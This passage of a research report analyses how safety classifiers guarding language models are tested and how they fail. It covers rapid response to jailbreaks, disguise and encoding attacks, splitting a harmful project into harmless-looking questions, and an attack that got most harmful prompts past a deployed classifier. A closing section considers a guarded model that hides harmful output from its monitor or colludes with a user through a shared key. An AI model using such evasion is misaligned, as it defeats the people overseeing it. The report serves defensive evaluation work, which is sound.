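An attack report may contain only a handful of examples, far fewer than developers normally use to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers would keep finding new jailbreaks, so they studied how well a developer could block a whole family of attacks after seeing very few of them. To make up for the shortage of examples, a language model writes many variations on each observed attack, and the developer uses these to update the defence.

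Their best method fine-tuned an input classifier on the variations. With one example of each type of jailbreak, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of a separate set of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If 24% of attempts had succeeded before the update, at most 0.1% of the first group and 1.6% of the second would succeed after it.

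The experiment is two years old, and attacks on today's agents can extend over many turns. But the gap between its two results is a good reason to read Anthropic's figure of over 99% narrowly. A classifier should do very well on the one technique it was trained to block, but an attacker who knows about the update will change the technique until it no longer resembles the training examples.

### Finding errors without labels

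Before retraining a classifier, a developer has to notice that it is making mistakes. Privacy rules can make this harder by limiting who may read the traffic. Anthropic at first kept all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. It now lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. It is also developing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where by default only the customer's staff can review it.

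Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested whether a second model can estimate a classifier's errors when people may not read the traffic. The second model, which this section will call the checker, receives a text x and the classifier's verdict ŷ, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label y:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

The researchers used 13 public datasets, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text. They set aside one dataset at a time, gave the checker labelled examples from the other 12, and tested it on the one set aside. This imitates moving from a developer's test data to unfamiliar traffic. The most successful checkers were versions of GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows the most accurate checker for each classifier.

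| Classifier | Share of verdicts that were correct | Accuracy of the checker | Datasets where the checker helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 9 of 13 |

A checker that accepted every verdict would be right exactly as often as the classifier, so the first column of figures is the baseline. The gains over it are large on average, but for Qwen3Guard the checker helped on fewer than half of the datasets. A developer wouldn't know in advance whether its own traffic resembled the datasets where the checker helped.

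These checkers are also more like ordinary classifiers than they seem, because with only two possible verdicts, predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as predicting "harmful". In effect, Faulkner and colleagues compared small classifiers with a larger, more capable one. A developer could screen all traffic with the larger model, but using it to check only a sample costs much less.

The method is better suited to finding mistakes than to measuring how common they are. In the example from the start of this report, a classifier makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million exchanges. Even a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of the correct verdicts would flag about 10,000 of them, ten times the number of real mistakes. The researchers' checkers were far less accurate than that on their test data. A reviewer with permission to read the exchanges the checker flagged could still find useful training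 examples among them.

Some privacy rules forbid even a model from reading the text. To work within such rules, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text with a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that roughly describes the text, with random errors added to protect the user. Training a small neural network on the fingerprints changed accuracy by +0.9, −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points for the three classifiers, so most of the benefit disappeared.

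### How many tests a new version needs

After any change, the developer has to measure both error rates again. The number of harmless exchanges needed for the false-positive rate depends on how rare false positives are:

n = 1.96² · (1 − p) / (p · r²)

Here p is the false-positive rate, r is the acceptable relative error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth (p = 0.001, r = 0.2) requires an n of about 96,000 exchanges. The classifier would flag about 96 of them, give or take 19. At a rate of 0.05%, the developer would need twice as many.

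Reviewers don't have to label all 96,000 exchanges. If harm is as rare in real traffic as in the earlier example, only about ten of them are harmful. Nearly all the unflagged exchanges are then harmless, so reviewers can read just the hundred or so flagged ones and count the mistakes. A developer who only wants to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% needs about 23,500 exchanges for each version of the classifier. That gives an 80% chance of noticing the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

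The computing cost is also manageable. A developer who replaces the guarded model has to generate new answers for an output or exchange classifier to judge. The average conversation that Sharma and colleagues measured had 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Generating 96,000 exchanges of that length would cost about $21,000 at Fable 5's list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If only the classifier has changed, the developer can reuse stored exchanges and pay for little more than running the classifier.

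Missed harm is harder to measure, because the developer needs realistic harmful requests. Suppose a classifier catches all n requests in a test. The highest miss rate m that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

With 300 requests, m is about 1%, so a classifier that catches all of them could still miss one request in a hundred. If it misses one of the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Anthropic would need a test of about this size to support its claim to block the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't state how many attempts it made.

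The calculation also assumes that the 300 requests are independent and come from the same source as the ones the classifier will face. Thirty requests rewritten ten times each provide less information than 300 independent ones. The same problem affects the 410 attempts in ExploitBench, which cover only 41 vulnerabilities. A perfect score on blunt requests for malware is almost no evidence that the classifier will catch a jailbreak that disguises them, since attackers choose the requests it is worst at recognising.

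Red-teaming addresses that problem, but its results are harder to turn into a rate. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty for its cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a steady rate, this would suggest that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average. But skill can matter more than time, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The bounty also tested the classifiers Anthropic had in June, and Anthropic replaced the cybersecurity classifier three weeks later.

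## Guarding a model more capable than the classifier

A classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. Anthropic has guarded Claude Opus 4 with classifiers built from its small Haiku models, because a classifier as large as Opus would process every conversation a second time at a similar cost per token. The gap in ability between classifier and model grows when a developer replaces the guarded model with a more capable one and keeps the old classifier. This gap matters more when the classifier needs to understand more of what the guarded model understands.

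### Why a weaker classifier may be enough

Judging an answer is often easier than producing it. A customs officer can recognise the blueprint of a gun without being able to design one. A classifier doesn't have to check whether the blueprint would work. When Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 moderation systems in *BELLS-O*, they deliberately did not check the facts in their harmful test responses, because a classifier's task is to recognise harmful intent and the type of content.

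Research on how well language models check answers gives this argument mixed support. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), dedicated checkers improve results in mathematics and programming, but one study found that a model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. Another found cases where models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) bears more directly on replacing the guarded model. It tested how well models could check solutions written by other models of different strengths. The checkers accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong ones when the writer was stronger. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which exposes their mistakes, while a strong model carries an early mistake through consistently. A classifier would presumably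 have the same trouble detecting a harmful hidden flaw, such as a deliberate weakness in a program. Instructions for making a weapon should be easier to recognise when a stronger model writes them, because clearer writing makes their subject more obvious.

The classifier also needs only one narrow skill. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers partly because a model that specialises in one task can do it with less computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard slightly outscored the much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying policies. In BELLS-O, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B caught 95.8% of harmful responses and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%. Neither flagged any harmless responses, and Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per item, compared with 1.12 for GPT-5.2. But the test items were all clearly harmful or harmless. When attackers disguise their requests, the classifier may need the much broader skill of interpreting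 any disguised request that the guarded model can interpret.

The guarded model's response can help an exchange classifier detect disguised requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that these requests often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the response partly undid the disguise. The response doesn't help if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer in a way the classifier can't interpret. More context seems to help in general. In *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 12 of 14 classifiers had a higher F1 on conversations about programming than on single statements or requests, and 13 of 14 did on cybersecurity.

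### What the classifier can miss

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways to disguise a message by encoding it that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic has built classifiers from Haiku 4.5, so an Opus model can probably read some messages that its classifier can't.

The classifier can still block a message it can't read. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block prompts that try to set up a code or make the answer unintelligible on its own. This seems to work, since most of the disguises that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. But harmless text can look strange too. On harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the specialised detectors in BELLS-O had a median false-positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. One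 commercial detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests.

A classifier can also interpret each message correctly but miss the harmful project that the messages form together. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions, and the classifier has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But if the attacker can divide the project into questions that look harmless on their own, the classifier will flag them only about as often as it flags ordinary messages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 20 get through is 98%.

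Showing the classifier the whole conversation helps only if the attacker asks all the questions in one conversation. A more capable guarded model could make the problem worse by working out for the attacker how the pieces fit together. BELLS-O does not test multi-turn attacks, agents or real traffic, so good scores on it are little evidence that a classifier lacks this weakness.

Constitutional classifiers may also struggle with new science, because their training examples are limited by the knowledge of the language model that generates them. If a later guarded model finds a new way to make a known chemical weapon, the classifier may still recognise the subject. A substance that nobody had considered dangerous would be harder to recognise, because neither the rules nor the examples would mention it. This concern is based on how developers build the classifiers, not on a measured failure.

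### Whether larger classifiers do better

Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Language models wrote the examples, half of them safe and half unsafe, from over 150 published safety policies. In their tests, larger classifiers did not always score higher. Llama Guard 3 1B had an average F1 of 48.5%, compared with 42.3% for the 8B version, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored 77.4%, compared with 74.9% for the 5B version.

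These are only two pairs, and the Llama Guard result is misleading. The published scores imply that about half of the 1B version's cybersecurity flags were correct, no better than random flagging on this test set, compared with about 98% of the 8B version's. The 8B version also caught more of the harmful cybersecurity examples (69.8% versus 53.3%). Flagging about half of everything raises the 1B version's average, while the 8B version flags too little in some domains and caught only 7.5% of harmful examples about programming.

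For Granite Guardian, the difference may come from the threshold at which each version flags an example. In finance, the 3B version caught 86.0% of the harmful examples and the 5B version caught 74.3%. But judging from the scores, the 3B version also flagged about 4% of the harmless examples, compared with about 0.5% for the 5B version. A different threshold might have reversed their order.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised systems with general-purpose models. The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The researchers collected 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. They gave six general-purpose models a short instruction to label each prompt as harmful or benign, and compared them with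 five specialised systems using this score:

score = ¼ · D_disguised + ¼ · D_direct + ½ · (1 − FPR)

The two D terms are the shares of disguised and direct harmful prompts that the system caught, and FPR is its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts. A system that gives every prompt the same verdict scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.926, and all six general models beat the best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, at 0.820. One specialised system, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts but almost none of the direct ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than the meaning of a harmful request.

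The study doesn't isolate the effect of size, because most of the vendors don't publish their systems' parameter counts. NeMo was a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Some of the other systems were designed only to detect jailbreaks, which partly explains why they missed direct requests. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used it to help label the prompts.

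The results of BELLS-O, the successor to this study, are less favourable to general models. The best specialised classifiers now match general models on direct requests. General models still do better on jailbreaks, with higher median detection on three of four datasets. But for prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads, a small dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, although the researchers asked these models to look for harm rather than injected instructions.

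Waibl and colleagues also compared newer or larger models with others from the same family on jailbreak detection.

| Change of model | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 76.6% to 77.7% | 25.6% to 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 90.5% to 86.4% | 15.9% to 12.5% |
| Ministral 3B to 14B | 74.4% to 68.3% | 29.3% to 9.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b | 67.3% to 88.2% | Increased |

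Except for gpt-oss, the more capable models mainly raised fewer false alarms, as Anthropic's larger classifiers generally did in chemistry. A developer can often use that improvement to catch more attacks by lowering the threshold. A weak classifier may therefore catch as many attacks as a strong one, but with more false alarms than users will accept.

### The cost of disguising a request

An attacker who gets past the classifier may still receive a poor answer, because disguising the request makes the guarded model's task harder. In Cunningham and colleagues' test on GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%, and the first disguise left the model only about 7 points above that.

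This protection could weaken as models improve. A model has to decode a disguised question as well as answer it. If it decodes the question wrongly, its scientific knowledge won't help, but a model that decodes easily can use more of its ability on the science.

Zhu and colleagues later tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless questions, mainly in biology. To imitate a determined attacker, they phrased the request ten ways for each jailbreak and kept the best result. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. More capable models lost the same or less on almost every jailbreak. In the transcripts they examined, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793).

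If two models are equally accurate on undisguised questions, the one that keeps 92.3% of its accuracy under a disguise will answer about 1.4 times as many disguised questions correctly as the one that keeps 66.9%. In practice the stronger model is also more accurate without the disguise, so more of the attacks that get past an old classifier would succeed.

Models still lose performance on some tasks. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training acted as an agent, the average loss was 40%. All the models came from one developer, and answers to harmless questions may not show exactly how well a model would answer dangerous ones.

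Some attacks barely reduce the guarded model's performance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with constitutional classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier. These figures count every exchange that the classifier allowed, whether or not the answer was useful. The researchers think that the attack changes the classifier's behaviour while leaving the question intact, which would mean that a classifier can fail even on a question well within its abilities.

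Zhu and colleagues recommend that a developer's argument for the safety of a frontier model not depend on jailbreaks making it less capable. Many of the disguises they tested either greatly reduced the model's accuracy or failed to get past the classifier, so the loss of accuracy is still an obstacle for less skilled attackers.

### A theorem about faster filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models can't be protected by a prompt filter that runs much faster than they do. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have several candidates, but all depend on unproven assumptions.

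Let G be any source of varied, innocent prompts. The theorem states that there are a model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, with two properties. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and G′ needs about as much computing time as G. For every filter F that runs significantly faster than M′:

P(F flags a prompt from G′) ≈ P(F flags a prompt from G)

F's true-positive rate on the harmful prompts is nearly the same as its false-positive rate on the innocent ones. If it flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts, it would catch only about 0.1% of the harmful ones. More training data would not help, because F lacks the computing time to tell the two apart.

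The theorem shows that no method for building fast prompt filters is guaranteed to work for every possible model. It does not show that any deployed model behaves like M′, and the paper acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also does not predict how often a small classifier will miss real jailbreaks or how it will perform on ordinary traffic. It covers only prompts, so an exchange classifier may still recognise a harmful answer that M′ writes in plain language.

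Ball and colleagues reply that attacks which look artificial in theory have later caused real damage. Their example is a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which people had considered an unlikely case until a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The example is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but it doesn't let a developer estimate how many attacks a particular classifier will miss.

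### Ways to narrow the gap

The simplest response is to build each new classifier from a newer base model, as Anthropic did when it moved from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. The classifier then improves along with the guarded model, though it is usually still smaller. Choosing a base model from the guarded model's family might also help slightly. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A classifier that does better on text from its own model family could do slightly worse if the developer replaced the guarded model with one from another family.

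A developer with enough computing power could remove the difference in ability by using a copy of the guarded model as the classifier. The copy has no knowledge that the guarded model lacks, but it could still catch harmful requests that the guarded model would answer. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer prompts that they classify as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

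Another response is to use a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reflect the meaning even when a smaller text classifier can't decode it. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it concerns filters without access to the model's internals. But a probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may miss the same new kinds of harm as a text classifier.

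Developers can also send doubtful requests to a less capable model. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, so the developer can set a lower threshold. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 would raise the true-positive rate from 75% to about 96% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. One in ten harmless requests would then get a weaker answer, which may be acceptable even if refusing that many would not be.

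Fallback, which sends flagged requests to an older model, limits what an attacker can gain from them. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort kept enough of its ability under most disguises that its average score on each of the five tests was higher than Sonnet 4.5's with no disguise. An attacker would therefore lose more capability by being sent to the older model than by using an average disguise. But fallback doesn't affect requests that the classifier confidently judges harmless, such as an innocent-looking step in a harmful project.

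### A guarded model that tries to avoid detection

All the classifier tests so far concern misuse by users. Sharma and colleagues designed their system to stop people without expert knowledge from getting reliable, detailed help with weapons. The red-teamers were human, both in their tests and in the more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the systems of Cunningham and colleagues. A jailbreak might work on the guarded model, but the model wasn't trying to deceive the classifier.

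A model that tried to avoid detection could respond to an ordinary request with harmful content that looks harmless, so an exchange classifier might have no suspicious prompt to read. It could also choose a disguise it finds easy to use, instead of a user-imposed one that makes its answers less accurate. The better the model understood the classifier's weaknesses, the less a narrow skill at recognising human jailbreaks would help.

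Ball and colleagues also prove results about models that cooperate in hiding harm. If a model shares a secret key with a malicious user, even a filter with more computing time than the model can't distinguish that user's prompts from innocent ones. To prove this, they assume only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles. A similar result holds when the malicious user needs only the model's public key, if public-key encryption exists.

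Another theorem in the paper states that for any model M, there is a model M′ and a standard of harm under which M′ produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than M′, so a larger classifier would not solve the problem. The theorem again assumes time-lock puzzles and shows only that such a model is possible. It also defines harm by what happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. The paper gives a more everyday example of a complicated plan to cut a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients.

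Sharma and colleagues mention that a future constitution could cover the threat of misaligned models. That would give the classifier examples of what such a model might write, but the examples would be another language model's guesses. To measure the protection, researchers would have to test the classifier on outputs from a model that was actually trying to get harmful content past it.
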